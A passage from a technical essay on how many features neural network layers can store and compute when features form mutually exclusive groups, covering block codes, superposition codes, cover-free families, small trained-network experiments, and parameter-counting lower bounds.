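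The table shows sufficient widths for ten groups of 100,000 features, with ε = 0.1 and random directions that succeed with 99 percent probability. Smaller widths may also work. The widths are calculated from the bound on random overlaps and are not published figures.

| Patterns the readouts must handle | Directions spread over the whole layer | One block per group |
|---|---|---|
| One given allowed pattern | 38,000 | 38,000 |
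| Every allowed pattern | 268,000 | 60,000 |
| Any ten features | 284,000 | 1,000,000 |

The blocks reduce the width by a factor of about 4.5 for every allowed pattern. The constants in the bounds make this factor closer to k/2 than to k. If any ten features could be active together, all ten might fall in the same block, and the bound would be no better than one neuron per feature.

Studies of other readouts also find that typical patterns need a width roughly proportional to k. Ivanitskiy and colleagues show that threshold readouts can recover random patterns with k up to order d/log m, but only up to order √d in the worst case. Li and colleagues find the sharp width for recovering random patterns with a common threshold,

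k · (√(2 ln k) + √(2 ln(m − k)))²,

which approaches 2k ln m when log k is small compared with log m.

Frady and colleagues' model is close to one with exclusive groups, because each position in their sequence holds one of D symbols and all positions share the same neurons. The decoder picks the symbol with the largest reading. By their approximation, storing M positions with an error probability p per symbol takes about 4M ln(D/(2p)) neurons. Ten positions with 100,000 possible symbols and an error probability of 0.001 need only about 700 neurons, because the decoder has to rank the right symbol first and nothing more. If a position can be empty, the decoder also needs a threshold, and it can miss a symbol as well as confuse it with another. In their experiments, codes trained by gradient descent did no better than random ones, although the network's recurrent weights were random and fixed.

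Without noise, thresholds would save even more neurons. Each group could have its own circle, which uses two neurons, so k groups of any size would fit in 2k neurons. Thresholds don't give this saving if the features can combine freely.

### When the groups are unknown, overlapping or violated

Building the blocks requires knowing which features are exclusive, and for rare features this takes a lot of data. If two independent features are each active on one input in a thousand, they occur together only once in a million inputs, so exclusivity becomes the more likely explanation only after several million inputs without a joint occurrence. Putting two compatible features in the same block causes errors when both are active, while putting two exclusive features in different blocks at worst wastes space.

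Exclusive groups can also overlap. "The speaker is a child" excludes both "the speaker is an adult" and "the speaker is married", but an adult can be married. The features for child and adult can share a block while "married" goes in another. The readouts still work, but the layer gains no capacity from the fact that children are not married.

In general, all features in a block must be mutually exclusive. Finding the fewest blocks is the graph-coloring problem, with an edge between every two features that can occur together. If each feature excludes only one other, there are m/2 blocks of two features each, and storing each pair in opposite directions on one neuron only halves the width.

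The width of the block design depends on the total number of groups, including those with no active feature. Suppose the million features form 1,000 groups of 1,000, and ten groups are active at a time. At ε = 0.1, each block needs more than 1,000 neurons by the formula, so the whole design needs more neurons than there are features. Random directions across the whole layer need at most the 284,000 neurons listed in the table. Ignoring logarithms, blocks are worthwhile only if there are fewer than about k² groups.

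Real inputs will sometimes activate more than one feature in a mutually exclusive group. For example, a text may be partly in French and partly in English. If two features in a block are active, their readouts are still within ε of 1, and the readouts of the other features in the block are at most 2ε instead of ε. The other blocks are unaffected. With ε = 0.1 and a threshold of 1/2, the readouts remain correct with up to four active features in one block.

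If r features are active in each block, the overlaps must shrink to ε/r to keep the error below ε, which makes the layer r² times wider. By this estimate, the advantage over a shared layer disappears once r reaches about √k, where k is the number of groups. With ten groups, that is about three active features per block.

On the circle of a hundred features, a single violation of mutual exclusivity is much worse. If features 1 and 3 are both active, their sum points toward feature 2 and is almost twice as long as either one alone. After the bias and gain, the output for feature 2 is about 506 when it should be 0, and 33 features have outputs above zero instead of two. If the active features are on opposite sides of the circle, they cancel and neither is detected.

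### Sparse superposition codes

Communication engineers use this one-of-many design too. Barron and Joseph (2010) developed sparse superposition codes for sending messages over a noisy channel in *Least Squares Superposition Codes of Moderate Dictionary Size*. The sender has a dictionary of random vectors, divided into L sections of B vectors each, and transmits the sum of one vector from each section. If B is a power of two, each section carries log₂ B bits of the message. Each section corresponds to a group of mutually exclusive features, and each of the vectors' n coordinates corresponds to a neuron.

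Every vector uses all n coordinates rather than a separate block for its section, and the decoder searches for the allowed combination closest to the received signal. Barron and Joseph prove that the probability of error falls exponentially with n at any rate below the channel's capacity, the highest rate at which reliable communication is possible. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 20, the capacity is about 2.2 bits per coordinate. Ten sections of 100,000 vectors carry 166 bits, so the minimum is about 76 coordinates, though a code with so few sections would not get very close to it.

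Taking one vector from each section does little to reduce n, as expected from the pattern counts for exclusive groups. Barron and Joseph note that arbitrary sets of L vectors would need a dictionary only 1/e as large for the same number of messages. They prefer sections mainly because they are simpler to implement and analyze. The monograph *Sparse Regression Codes* (2019) also uses sections because they make efficient decoders easier to design.

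Searching every combination is impractical, so *Toward Fast Reliable Communication at Rates Near Capacity with Gaussian Noise* (Barron and Joseph, 2010) uses a decoder that works in steps. At each step, the decoder accepts the vectors whose overlap with the remaining signal exceeds a threshold, then subtracts their contribution. If all sections have equal strength, it is reliable only up to a rate of half a nat (about 0.72 bits) per coordinate, even with very little noise. It therefore needs at least 2L ln B coordinates, or about 230 in the example. This is close in form to the 2k ln m that Li and colleagues found for a single round of thresholds. To approach capacity, Barron and Joseph give the sections different strengths, so the decoder can find and subtract the strongest first.

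The codes do not depend on finely tuned vectors. *Sparse Superposition Codes with Binomial Dictionary are Capacity-Achieving with Maximum Likelihood Decoding* (2025) proves that they also reach capacity when the vectors' entries are drawn from a binomial distribution, which has only finitely many values. But the error probabilities are averages over messages, so the guarantees hold for typical messages, not necessarily every message. The decoders are also much more powerful than one linear readout per feature.

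## Sharing neurons among mutually exclusive computations

Storage blocks save space because only one member of an exclusive group uses the block's neurons at a time. The same idea can apply to the features a layer computes. A word is never both a plural noun and a past-tense verb, so a layer that computes "noun AND plural" and "verb AND past tense" might use the same neurons for both.

### The sharing graph

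We can use the same graph method that assigns features to storage blocks to find which functions can share neurons. Each node is a function the layer computes, and an edge joins two functions if some input activates both. Joined functions get different colors, so all functions of the same color can share one set of neurons because no two are ever active together.

Compilers solve this problem when they assign a program's intermediate values to registers, the processor's fastest storage locations. *Register Allocation & Spilling via Graph Coloring* (Chaitin, 1982) describes an IBM compiler that had to fit any number of these values into 32 registers. The compiler builds a graph that joins two values if the program ever needs both at once, then tries to color it with 32 colors, one per register, so that joined values get different colors. It sets aside any value with fewer than 32 neighbors,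 since a register will always be free for it later, and repeats this on the smaller graph. If every remaining value has 32 or more neighbors, the compiler picks one to keep in slower ordinary memory.

Ke, Meng and colleagues (2017), in *LightGBM*, used the same kind of graph to shrink datasets. The running time of their decision-tree program grows with the number of columns, so the program bundles together columns that are rarely nonzero in the same row, such as columns that each mark the presence of one word. They proved that finding the smallest number of bundles is NP-hard, so the program uses a greedy method. It goes through the columns, starting with those that have the most conflicts (rows where two columns are both nonzero), and adds each one to an existing bundle if the total number of conflicts stays under a limit.

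A register needs no label to show which value it holds, because the compiler settles this when it generates the instructions that use the register. A network applies the same weights to every input, so the neurons' values have to show which function was active. Values in a merged column likewise have to show which original column they came from. If one column has values from 0 to 10 and another has values from 0 to 20, Ke and colleagues add 10 to the second, so any value above 10 in the merged column must come from the second.

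A decision tree can pick out a range of values with two comparisons, but a single weighted sum can't. *Chromatic Learning for Sparse Datasets* (2020) notes that preparing merged data for other models usually means giving each value its own column again, which undoes the merging. A layer with linear readouts therefore needs a code spread over several neurons.

Mutually exclusive outputs are also not enough for two ANDs to share a neuron, because one input can activate a feature from each AND. Suppose a single neuron computes both "noun AND plural" and "verb AND past tense" by adding the four features and subtracting 1. For the word "are", a plural verb in the present tense, the neuron outputs 2 − 1 = 1, although neither AND is true. A single shared neuron works only if no input activates two features from different ANDs. If each function has several neurons, such an input may affect only some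 of them, and a readout can still give the right answer.

In the simplest case, the graph has no edges. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* describes a 2025 construction by Gibson in which many small circuits share one wider network and exactly one circuit runs on each input. The construction uses sparse blocks of memory and makes no errors.

### A code on nine neurons

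Suppose a layer has nine neurons, each either on or off. Each function uses a subset of them and turns on the whole subset when the function is active. A readout counts a function as active if all its neurons are on.

If at most one function is active at a time, an error occurs only when one subset contains another, because the larger subset then also triggers the readout of the smaller. No four-neuron subset contains another, so each of the 126 can be assigned to a different function. A theorem by Emanuel Sperner shows that no larger collection of subsets avoids this error.

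If two functions can be active together, these subsets no longer work. Active functions with neurons 1, 2, 5, 6 and 3, 4, 7, 8 would also turn on every neuron of the function with 1, 2, 3, 4. The subsets have to overlap less. One solution arranges the neurons in a three-by-three grid, numbered row by row:

| | | |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 7 | 8 | 9 |

The three rows, the three columns and the six diagonals, which wrap around at the edges, make twelve lines of three neurons each. The diagonals are 159, 267, 348, 357, 168 and 249. Mathematicians call this arrangement the affine plane with nine points. Any two lines share at most one neuron, so two active functions turn on at most two of any other function's three neurons.

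No other three-neuron subset can be added to the twelve lines, because they already include every pair of neurons. A new subset would share two neurons with one line and its third neuron with another. Allowing two functions to be active at once therefore reduces the number of functions from 126 to 12, only three more than with one neuron per function.

Real features can fall between these cases, with some pairs able to be active together and others not. *Cover-free families on graphs* (Parida and Moura, 2026) studies codes for this situation, using a graph that joins two functions if they can be active together. Twelve functions need six neurons if all are mutually exclusive, and nine if any two can be active together. If the functions form a ring, and each can be active only alone or with one of its two neighbors, seven neurons are enough.

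Parida and Moura also consider a weaker requirement, that only the subsets of joined functions must not contain one another. The number of neurons then depends only on the number of colors. The ring of twelve needs two colors and therefore two neurons, but six functions share each neuron, so the layer's activations don't identify which of the six is active. A code that does identify the active function needs up to five more neurons in this case.

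When the number of functions m is large and at most two are active at once, exclusivity reduces the number of neurons needed by at most a constant factor. A layer needs about log₂ m neurons if all the functions are mutually exclusive, at most about 1.9 log₂ m for a ring, and between 3.1 log₂ m and 5.5 log₂ m if any two functions can be active together. The savings grow when more functions are active at once.

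### Superimposed codes

A superimposed code, also called a cover-free family, is a collection of subsets in which no subset is contained in the union of k others. The twelve lines are an example with k = 2. As k increases, the number of neurons needed grows almost as fast as k².

A rough argument shows why. Each subset must have more than k neurons, because k other functions could each turn on one of them. If each subset is a random fraction ρ of the layer, k other subsets can cover up to about a fraction kρ of any one subset's neurons. This fraction must stay below 1, so the layer must be more than k times as wide as a subset and therefore have more than k² neurons.

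Parida and Moura give the exact bounds as order (k²/log k) · log m from below and order k² log m from above. These have almost the same form as Garg and colleagues' bounds for linear readouts, and the lower bound again depends on features being able to combine freely.

In 1985, Erdős, Frankl and Füredi described a way to build such codes from polynomials. For example, a layer of 31² = 961 neurons can have one neuron for each pair (x, y) of whole numbers from 0 to 30. Each function gets a different polynomial f of degree at most 3, calculated modulo 31, and uses the 31 neurons (x, f(x)). Any two of these polynomials agree at three points at most, so ten active functions can cover at most 30 of another function's 31 neurons.

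There are 31⁴ = 923,521 such polynomials, so 961 neurons can represent that many functions with any ten active at a time. If all the functions were mutually exclusive, Sperner's theorem shows that 23 neurons would be enough. If they formed ten exclusive groups of about 92,000, each group could have its own block of 19 neurons, because 19 neurons have 92,378 subsets of nine. The total would be 190 neurons, about a fifth as many as the polynomial code uses. (These numbers are worked out here from the two constructions.)

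Both designs leave the readout a margin of only one active neuron. It must distinguish 31 from 30 in the polynomial code and nine from eight in the blocks. A linear readout with a small fixed error needs subsets that overlap much less, which requires more neurons.

### Random wiring with exclusive groups

These codes assume that every function's neurons turn on correctly, but in the universal-AND layer, other active features can interfere. Each feature connects to a fraction p of the layer's d neurons, and the readout for the AND of a and b averages the N = p²d neurons that connect to both.

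Suppose the features form k exclusive groups with one active feature in each. If a is active and b is not, each of the other k − 1 groups, including b's, has one active feature besides a. Each of these features adds about p to the readout, so the error is about (k − 1)p. The error is the same if any k features can be active together. Exclusivity prevents the other members of a's group from interfering, but it does not reduce the number of active features, and the random wiring treats them all alike.

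The layer doesn't need to compute the AND of two features in the same group, because it is always false. This saves a little work, since with k equal groups, only about 1/k of feature pairs are in the same group.

Hänni and colleagues treat k as a constant in their main single-layer theorem, and their proofs imply different rates of growth in width as k increases. The proof sketch for that theorem limits the error to about k² log² m/√d, which would require a width proportional to k⁴. It assumes that every affected neuron receives nearly all the other active features at once. A later theorem gives an error of about k/√d, ignoring logarithms, and so a width proportional to k². Its proof sets aside rare collisions.

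A direct count, not taken from the paper, gives a width that grows as k² for one given pattern and as k³ for a guarantee on every pattern. To keep the error (k − 1)p below ε, p must be below about ε/k. If the pattern is chosen without regard to the wiring, N needs to grow only with log m for the random errors to average out. Since d = N/p², the width then grows as k².

An adversary who knows the wiring can do more damage by choosing k − 1 other features that each reach a different one of the N neurons in the average. Each of them adds at least 1/N to the readout, so N must be at least about k/ε. The width is then at least of order

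(k/ε)/(ε/k)² = k³/ε³.

Exclusivity does not prevent this attack. If each group has many more than k/ε features, almost any given neuron is connected to at least one feature in almost every group, so the adversary can choose one connected feature from each of those groups.

Sharing also makes errors occur together, because outputs that share readings can all fail at once. A rare failure may therefore still add many errors to the average. Li and colleagues show that, in their model with random sparse inputs, it can take fewer neurons to make every output correct with high probability than to bring the expected number of errors close to zero.

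### One block for each pair of groups

Connecting neurons according to the groups can avoid interference from third features altogether. Each pair of groups, A and B, has its own block of w neurons. Each neuron in the block connects to a random half of the features in A and a random half of those in B, with weights of 1 and a bias of −1. At most one feature from each group is active, so a neuron outputs 1 if it connects to the active features of both groups, and 0 otherwise.

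To read the AND of a and b:

1. Add the outputs of all neurons that connect to both a and b or to neither.
2. Subtract the outputs of all neurons that connect to only one of them.
3. Multiply the result by 4/w.

If a and b are both active, all the neurons that connect to both respond, and no others do. There are about w/4 of them, so the readout is close to 1. If a is active together with another feature of B, about half of the responding neurons connect to b. Their outputs cancel those of the other half, so the readout is close to 0. The outputs also cancel if neither a nor b is active. If one of the two groups has no active feature, every neuron in the block outputs 0.

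The remaining error comes from the random connections and is typically about 2/√w. For groups of q features, standard bounds on random sums show that a block width of order log(q)/ε² keeps every readout in one block within ε of the truth on every allowed pattern. There are k(k − 1)/2 blocks. To cover them all at once, a total width of order

k² log(m)/ε²

is enough. This construction is derived here and does not come from Hänni and colleagues' paper.

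With ten groups of 1,000 features and ε = 0.1, the bounds give about 30,000 neurons per block, or 1.4 million in all. The layer makes 45 million ANDs readable, about 33 per neuron.

The table compares how the widths grow with k at a fixed accuracy, ignoring logarithms.

| Patterns the readouts must handle | Random wiring with averaging | One block per pair of groups |
|---|---|---|
| One given allowed pattern | k² | k² |
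| Every allowed pattern | at least k³ | k² |

Blocks reduce the required width by a factor of about k when the layer must handle every allowed pattern, but by no power of k when it only has to handle a typical one. The same is true of storage blocks. The table compares two particular constructions, so it doesn't prove that exclusivity reduces the width of the best possible layer. A better wiring or readout might achieve k² for freely combining features too.

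The block design also works when its inputs are in superposition. Each group can store its features as on-off codes on w neurons, where each code marks one feature's connections. The i-th neuron in the block for A and B then needs only two inputs, the i-th neuron of A's code and the i-th neuron of B's. It doesn't have to add up noisy readings of many features, which raised the width of the sparse random wiring to about m^(2/3). A layer can also avoid this extra width without exclusivity. Hänni and colleagues show that their layer with Gaussian weights can handle superposed inputs when the number of features is any fixed power of the width, provided k stays constant.

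Like storage blocks, these blocks waste neurons on groups with no active feature, but they tolerate violations of exclusivity less well. If two features of A are active together with b, the readout for the AND of each one with b is about 1/2 instead of 1, so a threshold of 1/2 can't detect either reliably.

### Matching tokens with an attention head

A 2024 online discussion of an early draft of the universal-AND work included an example of a computation that needs very few resources because of exclusivity. The task was to find an earlier copy of the current token (a word or piece of a word). In a transformer, an attention head can do this by giving each position in the text two vectors, a query and a key. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at other positions and attends most to those with the largest overlap.

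A reader proposed spacing the tokens around a circle, like the hundred stored features, and using each token's point as both its query and its key. The overlap between a query and a key is then largest when their tokens are the same. With unlimited numerical precision, two dimensions are enough for a vocabulary of any size. A third dimension can give the start of the text a score slightly below a perfect match, so the head attends there when no copy exists.

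With 50,000 tokens, though, the closest wrong token has an overlap only about eight billionths below that of a match.

The reply was that this works because each position contains exactly one token. If several features can be active at one position, their points on the circle add up, and the sum no longer identifies them. To prevent this, the overlap between any two features has to stay below about 1 divided by the largest number of features that can be active together. The features then need nearly orthogonal directions, as in the general theory.

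They agreed that a network could reserve a separate two-dimensional space for the tokens, but training would have to learn that arrangement, and they saw no good reason to expect it by default. They also suggested a version that uses about log m dimensions for m tokens and works with random token vectors, so it doesn't depend on any special arrangement.

### Recognizing pairs of names

In another small experiment, two researchers tested whether a trained network would find a shared code like the ones above. They used a list of eight famous athletes, including Babe Ruth, Peyton Manning and Michael Jordan. Each example paired one first name with one last name from the list. The network was trained to output 1 if the names belonged to the same athlete and 0 for a mismatch such as "Peyton Ruth". Each name had its own input, so the first names formed one mutually exclusive group and the last names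 another.

The researchers first designed a network by hand with six ReLU neurons. Each neuron connects to the first and last names of four athletes with weights of 1 and has a bias of −1, so it outputs 1 when it receives one of these first names and one of these last names. Each athlete has a different set of three neurons. The output layer adds up the neurons' outputs and subtracts 2.5, and a positive total means the pair is famous.

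| Input | Active neurons | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 1, 3 and 5 | 0.5 |
| Peyton Ruth | 1 and 3 | −0.5 |
| Babe Jordan | none | −2.5 |

In this network, "Peyton Ruth" mistakenly triggers two neurons because Peyton Manning and Babe Ruth share them, but the third neuron keeps the answer correct. The first three neurons hold a three-digit binary code for each athlete, and the last three hold another. Each binary digit takes two neurons, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons. Four athletes need four neurons, which is no fewer than using one neuron per athlete.

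The code could hold more names. Any two different sets of three neurons share at most two, so all 20 three-neuron subsets of the six neurons would work with the same threshold. Twelve neurons with six per athlete could recognize 924 athletes instead of 64. (The experiment did not include these larger codes.)

The researchers then trained a network with six neurons on the original eight athletes, and it only partly matched their design. A couple of neurons gave evidence for famous pairs as intended, but others worked in twos to give evidence against mismatches.

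These pairs of neurons use a different method. Each first name has its own score and the matching last name has the opposite score:

| First name | Score | Last name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babe | +1 | Ruth | −1 |
| Peyton | +2 | Manning | −2 |
| Michael | +3 | Jordan | −3 |

The scores of a famous pair sum to zero. The mismatched name "Peyton Ruth" gives 2 − 1 = 1. One neuron outputs the sum when it is positive, and the other outputs its absolute value when it is negative, so any mismatch activates exactly one of them. Two neurons can therefore recognize any number of pairs, as long as no first or last name appears in more than one pair.

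The researchers also trained networks with two neurons, using a variant of ReLU that still responds slightly to negative sums. These networks reliably learned the scoring method if their weights started negative. From other starting points, something had to keep them from getting stuck, such as noise from small training batches. Randomly changing the learned weights by about 10 percent reduced accuracy, but more training restored the perfect solution. Recovery was harder after larger changes.

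The scoring method needs so few neurons because it doesn't preserve the athlete's identity. Every famous pair sums to zero, so a later layer can't recover which athlete the input named. A network that has to recall facts about the athlete would need something like the voting design, where each athlete has a distinct set of active neurons. The researchers expected that some networks use the voting design alone, but they had not found one.

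Both designs rely on exclusivity. If the input could contain several names, the scores for "Babe", "Peyton" and "Jordan" would add up to 1 + 2 − 3 = 0, and the scoring network would wrongly detect a famous pair. In the voting network, two first names alone could activate a neuron that connects to both.

### Experiments that could test exclusivity

No published experiment appears to vary how exclusive features are while measuring how many features a layer can compute per neuron. The name networks were trained only on inputs with one first name and one last name.

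*Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) trains a toy model on groups of mutually exclusive features, with features in different groups independent of each other. The model tends to give overlapping directions to features in the same group and more nearly orthogonal directions to features in different groups. But its task is to reconstruct its input, so the result concerns storage, not computation.

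Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) study computation directly in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, the work that found output channels in trained networks. In networks trained on logical formulas, accuracy broke down when a formula became too large for its codes to fit in the layer. These experiments show that packing limits matter in trained networks, but they varied the size of the formula, not which features could be active together.

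The 50-neuron network in *Compressed Computation* would be a convenient starting point for a direct test. Each of its 100 features is active independently on 2 percent of inputs, so an average of two are active at once. The trained network uses five to seven neurons for each feature, and each neuron is shared by ten to twelve features. The particular choice of neurons matters little, since replacing the learned assignment with a designed code that had five neurons per feature and small overlaps raised the loss by only about 12 percent.

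One version of the test would activate any two of the 100 features on each input, and another would activate one feature from each of two groups of 50. Each feature would be active equally often in both versions, so any difference would come from exclusivity. If training produces a code that ignores the groups, the calculation for random wiring suggests that the typical error would hardly change. If training takes advantage of exclusivity, it might assign the two groups to largely separate sets of neurons.

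## The parameter limit that exclusivity leaves in place

Exclusivity lowers the number of neurons needed by reducing interference. But Adler and Shavit derive their lower bound of order √(m′ log m′) neurons by counting how many different tasks the weights must be able to specify, so the bound doesn't depend on interference. The number of tasks can stay the same even if only one feature is ever active.

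### The counting argument

The argument needs a fixed architecture, a set U of admissible inputs and a family of functions on U. The architecture is a rule T that maps a parameter string and an input to an output. Each function F in the family must have a parameter string P(F) such that T(P(F), u) = F(u) for every u in U.

Two functions that differ on some input in U can't share a parameter string, because T would then give the same outputs for both. A family of N functions therefore needs N strings. Since B bits have only 2^B settings,

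B ≥ log₂ N.

If the strings can vary in length, some functions may get shorter ones, but fewer than one function in 500 can have a string more than ten bits shorter than this limit.

The proof assumes nothing about how T works, so it covers any wiring and any activation function, and no form of superposition can get around the bound. But the bound applies to the family of functions as a whole, and a single function may need far fewer bits. For example, a short description is enough to specify that every feature moves one place along a list. Adler and Shavit therefore treat the bound as a limit on what an architecture can express before training, not on any one trained model.

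To turn bits into neurons, suppose the network has L weight matrices, each d by d, with b bits per weight. Leaving out the biases, it holds Lbd² bits, so

d ≥ √(log₂ N / (Lb)).

As Shi and colleagues stress, this limits the width only if the depth and precision are fixed. A deeper network or one with more precise weights could be narrower. Adler and Shavit's construction needs a constant number of bits per weight on average if common weight values get shorter codes than rare ones. With fixed-length numbers, it needs on the order of log log m′ bits per weight.

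### Permuting exclusive features

The simplest task in the paper is a permutation, which maps each of m input features to a different one of m output features. Inputs with a single active feature are enough to tell any two permutations apart, so Adler and Shavit's bound for this task holds even when the features are completely exclusive.

For 1,000 features there are 1,000! permutations, which take about 8,530 bits to tell apart. With two weight matrices and four bits per weight, the layer needs at least 33 neurons. The number of permutations is the same whether the features exclude one another or combine freely. (The figures for 1,000 features here and below are calculated from the theorem and are not in the paper.)

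The parameter limit also stays the same if the features form ten exclusive groups of 100, with one feature active in each. Replacing one active feature with another from its group turns one output off and another on, which shows which output each of the two features maps to.

The count falls only if the groups restrict the task as well as the inputs. Suppose the output features also form ten fixed groups of 100, and each input group must map onto a single output group. Only 10! × (100!)¹⁰ permutations meet this condition, so specifying one takes about 5,270 bits. The lower bound on the number of neurons then falls by 21 percent.

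### Choosing which ANDs to compute

Exclusivity does restrict the task when a layer computes ANDs, because the AND of two features in the same group is always false. In the ten-group example, this leaves 450,000 of the 499,500 ANDs, so specifying one takes 18.78 bits instead of 18.93. With k equal groups, the reduction is about log₂(k/(k − 1)) bits per AND, which is one bit for two groups and less for more groups. If all the features belong to one group, every AND is false and the layer has nothing to compute, but specifying a permutation still takes as many bits as it would without exclusivity.

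Clusters make a larger difference. If the ten features in each cluster always fire together, an AND depends only on which clusters its two features belong to. There are 4,950 pairs of different clusters. An AND within a cluster is true whenever that cluster is active, so these ANDs add only one function for each of the 100 clusters. Specifying one of these 5,050 functions takes about 12.3 bits.

| | Free combination | Ten exclusive groups | Clusters that fire as units |
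|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct ANDs | 499,500 | 450,000 | 5,050 |
| Bits to specify one AND | 18.93 | 18.78 | 12.30 |
| Bits for 1,000 ANDs in a given order | 18,929 | 18,778 | 12,149 |
| Bits for 1,000 ANDs in any order | 10,399 | 10,249 | 3,620 |

The last row uses a second bound from Adler and Shavit, for networks that may produce the outputs in any order. Dividing the number of possible lists by 1,000! removes the 8,530 bits needed to specify an order.

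The number of neurons grows with the square root of the number of bits, so the savings in neurons are even smaller. For ordered lists, exclusive groups lower the bound on neurons by 0.4 percent and clusters lower it by 20 percent.

### Features that never differ

The cluster figures depend on whether features that always have the same value count as one feature or several. In the counting argument, they count as one because they are the same function on U, so the cluster example has 100 features. A layer of 100 neurons could give each cluster its own neuron and still provide a readout for all 1,000 named features, so it would seem to compute ten features per neuron without any overlap between directions.

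Counting them separately makes sense because they may differ on other inputs. "December" and "Christmas" might always appear together in one set of texts but not in another. If the network has to handle both sets correctly, U must include both. Once U has enough inputs to tell every AND apart, the number of ANDs returns to 499,500 and the bits per AND rise by more than half, even if those inputs almost never occur.

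### Allowing errors

Real networks make mistakes, so Adler and Shavit also prove a version in which the network may be wrong on a fraction ε of U, for any ε below one half. Functions that differ on very few inputs no longer need different weights, because a network that computes one of them is wrong about the other only on those few inputs.

The proof therefore uses a robust subfamily, in which any two functions differ on more than a fraction 2ε of the inputs. A network meant to compute a member F is wrong on at most a fraction ε of the inputs, so its outputs are closer to F than to any other member. This means the weights identify F and must contain at least as many bits as it takes to specify a member of the subfamily.

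For permutations, Adler and Shavit build the subfamily by choosing one permutation, discarding all others too similar to it, and repeating. This gives at least ((1 − 2ε)m)! permutations. With 1,000 features and errors allowed on up to 10 percent of inputs, the subfamily has at least 800! permutations, so the network still needs about 6,570 bits. With errors allowed on up to 25 percent, it needs about 3,770 bits. Both figures hold when only one feature is active at a time.

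For ANDs, the result depends on the choice of U. Suppose the list has 1,000 ANDs and U contains every input with two active features. The correct outputs are all 0 on 99.8 percent of these inputs, so a network that always outputs zeros would pass without any parameters. To prevent this, Adler and Shavit build U from one input for each AND, with only that AND's two features active. A network then has to get most of the ANDs right when they are true.

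Exclusive groups allow these inputs if a group can be empty. If every group must have an active feature, the proof needs a small change that is not in the paper. One feature in each group becomes a filler that is not part of any AND. The active features in each input are then the two features of one AND and the fillers in the other eight groups. Exactly one AND is still true on each input, and 441,045 of the 450,000 ANDs remain.

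### Pairs that almost never occur together

Many pairs of features are nearly exclusive. For example, two particular drugs might be mentioned together in only one of a million inputs. Under Adler and Shavit's choice of U, an AND for this pair requires as many bits as any other, because each AND has one input and all inputs count equally.

The proof also works if inputs are weighted by how often they occur, but the bound can then disappear. If the 1,000 features are independent, a given pair is active together on one input in 10,000, so at most 10 percent of inputs make any of 1,000 ANDs true. A network that always outputs zeros is therefore right on at least 90 percent of inputs, and with ε = 0.1 it needs no parameters.

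Near-exclusivity therefore saves parameters only if the network is allowed to get the rare combinations wrong. Those errors may be acceptable when the combination is an unusual pair of topics, but not when it is two drugs that are dangerous together.

### The gap above the lower bound

When the number of active features is constant, Adler and Shavit's construction is wider than the lower bound by a factor of order √(log m′), which is about 4.5 for a million features. For permutations, exclusivity can't reduce the construction's width by more than this factor, apart from constant factors, because the lower bound holds even with one active feature.

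The gap is much larger when more features are active. For k active features, the construction is wider by a further factor of order k · 2^k · log m, while the lower bound does not grow with k. The theorem doesn't settle whether exclusivity removes this factor, but the way the factor arises gives some indication.

It comes from features that take part in more than √m′ of the ANDs. When two of them are active at once, they disturb a large part of the layer. A special neuron detects this and turns off every AND that combines such a feature with a rarely used one. This is correct if only two features are active, because none of those ANDs can be true. A third active feature could make one of them true, and the network would still turn it off.

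To avoid this, Adler and Shavit make many pairs of copies of the network and randomly send each feature to one copy in each pair. A copy outputs zeros if it receives more than two active features, and computes an AND correctly if the only active features it receives are that AND's two inputs. The final output is the sum of the copies' outputs, capped at 1.

When k features are active, each pair of copies separates a given two of them from the other k − 2 with probability 1/2^(k−1). Guaranteeing this separation for every possible pattern therefore takes a number of copies that grows exponentially with k. By this argument, ten active features out of 1,000 would take about 60,000 copies.

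If the features form ten known groups, 45 copies are enough, one for each pair of groups. Each copy receives at most two active features and computes only the ANDs between its two groups. The total width is at most about √45, or 6.7, times the width needed for two active features, ignoring logarithmic factors. For k groups, the factor is of order k.

But most of this saving is possible without exclusivity. If each copy receives a random fifth of the features instead of half, it isolates a given pair with probability 0.2² × 0.8⁸, or about 1 in 149. About 8,600 copies are enough for any ten active features. If each copy receives a fraction 2/k of the features, the number of copies grows as k³ log m instead of exponentially. Each copy handles only about 4/k² of the ANDs and can be narrower, so the total width grows by a factor of order k² log m.

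Both arrangements are sketches that do not appear in the paper. They suggest that exclusivity saves a factor of about k log m here, not an exponential one.

### Storing facts

Recalling facts is a natural example of computing with exclusive features, because a prompt such as "The capital of France is" has one subject and one relation, and the model has to produce one answer. *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories* (Nichani, Lee and Bietti, 2024) studies how many such facts a transformer can hold.

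Their simplest memory is a single d-by-d matrix. Each input x has a random vector e_x of length 1, and each answer y has a random vector u_y. If f(x) is the right answer for x, the matrix is

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ, summed over all N facts.

Multiplying W by e_x gives the right answer's vector plus a small amount of every other answer's vector. The model outputs the answer whose vector overlaps most with the result.

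A rough estimate puts the number of facts N that the matrix can store at about d², ignoring logarithmic factors. The right answer scores about 1. A wrong answer's score is mostly a sum of N terms with random signs, each about 1/d in size, so it is typically about √N/d, which is below 1 when N is smaller than d². Nichani and colleagues prove this capacity for facts that all have different answers. If the vectors were orthogonal, the matrix could store only d facts.

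This interference comes from the other facts stored in the same weights, which are present on every input. Exclusivity doesn't prevent it, because having only one input feature active at a time removes only the interference from other active features.

A layer with h hidden neurons between d-dimensional inputs and outputs can store about hd facts, again ignoring logarithmic factors. Nichani and colleagues show that one attention layer followed by such a layer can answer every question about S subjects and R relations if hd is at least about SR. The attention layer must also be large enough to pick out the subject and relation from irrelevant tokens.

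In their model, each relation has its own set of possible answers, so no answer is both a capital and a president. This reduces the number of bits per fact, much as fixed output groups did for permutations. With 16 relations and 1,000 possible answers for each, specifying an answer takes about 10 bits instead of the 14 needed to choose among all 16,000.

*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies the counting argument to facts. If each of K inputs can have any of V answers, there are V^K possible tables of facts. An architecture that can store any of these tables therefore needs at least order K log V parameters, assuming a constant number of bits per parameter.

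They also construct a layer that nearly reaches this limit. Each hidden neuron multiplies two random weighted sums of the input, and the output weights come from a formula based on the facts. The effect is similar to the matrix memory, except that the overlap between two inputs is squared, so inputs that are only slightly similar interfere less. For F facts with random vectors, the right answer beats every other by a margin of at least

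1 − C√(F log F / (hd)),

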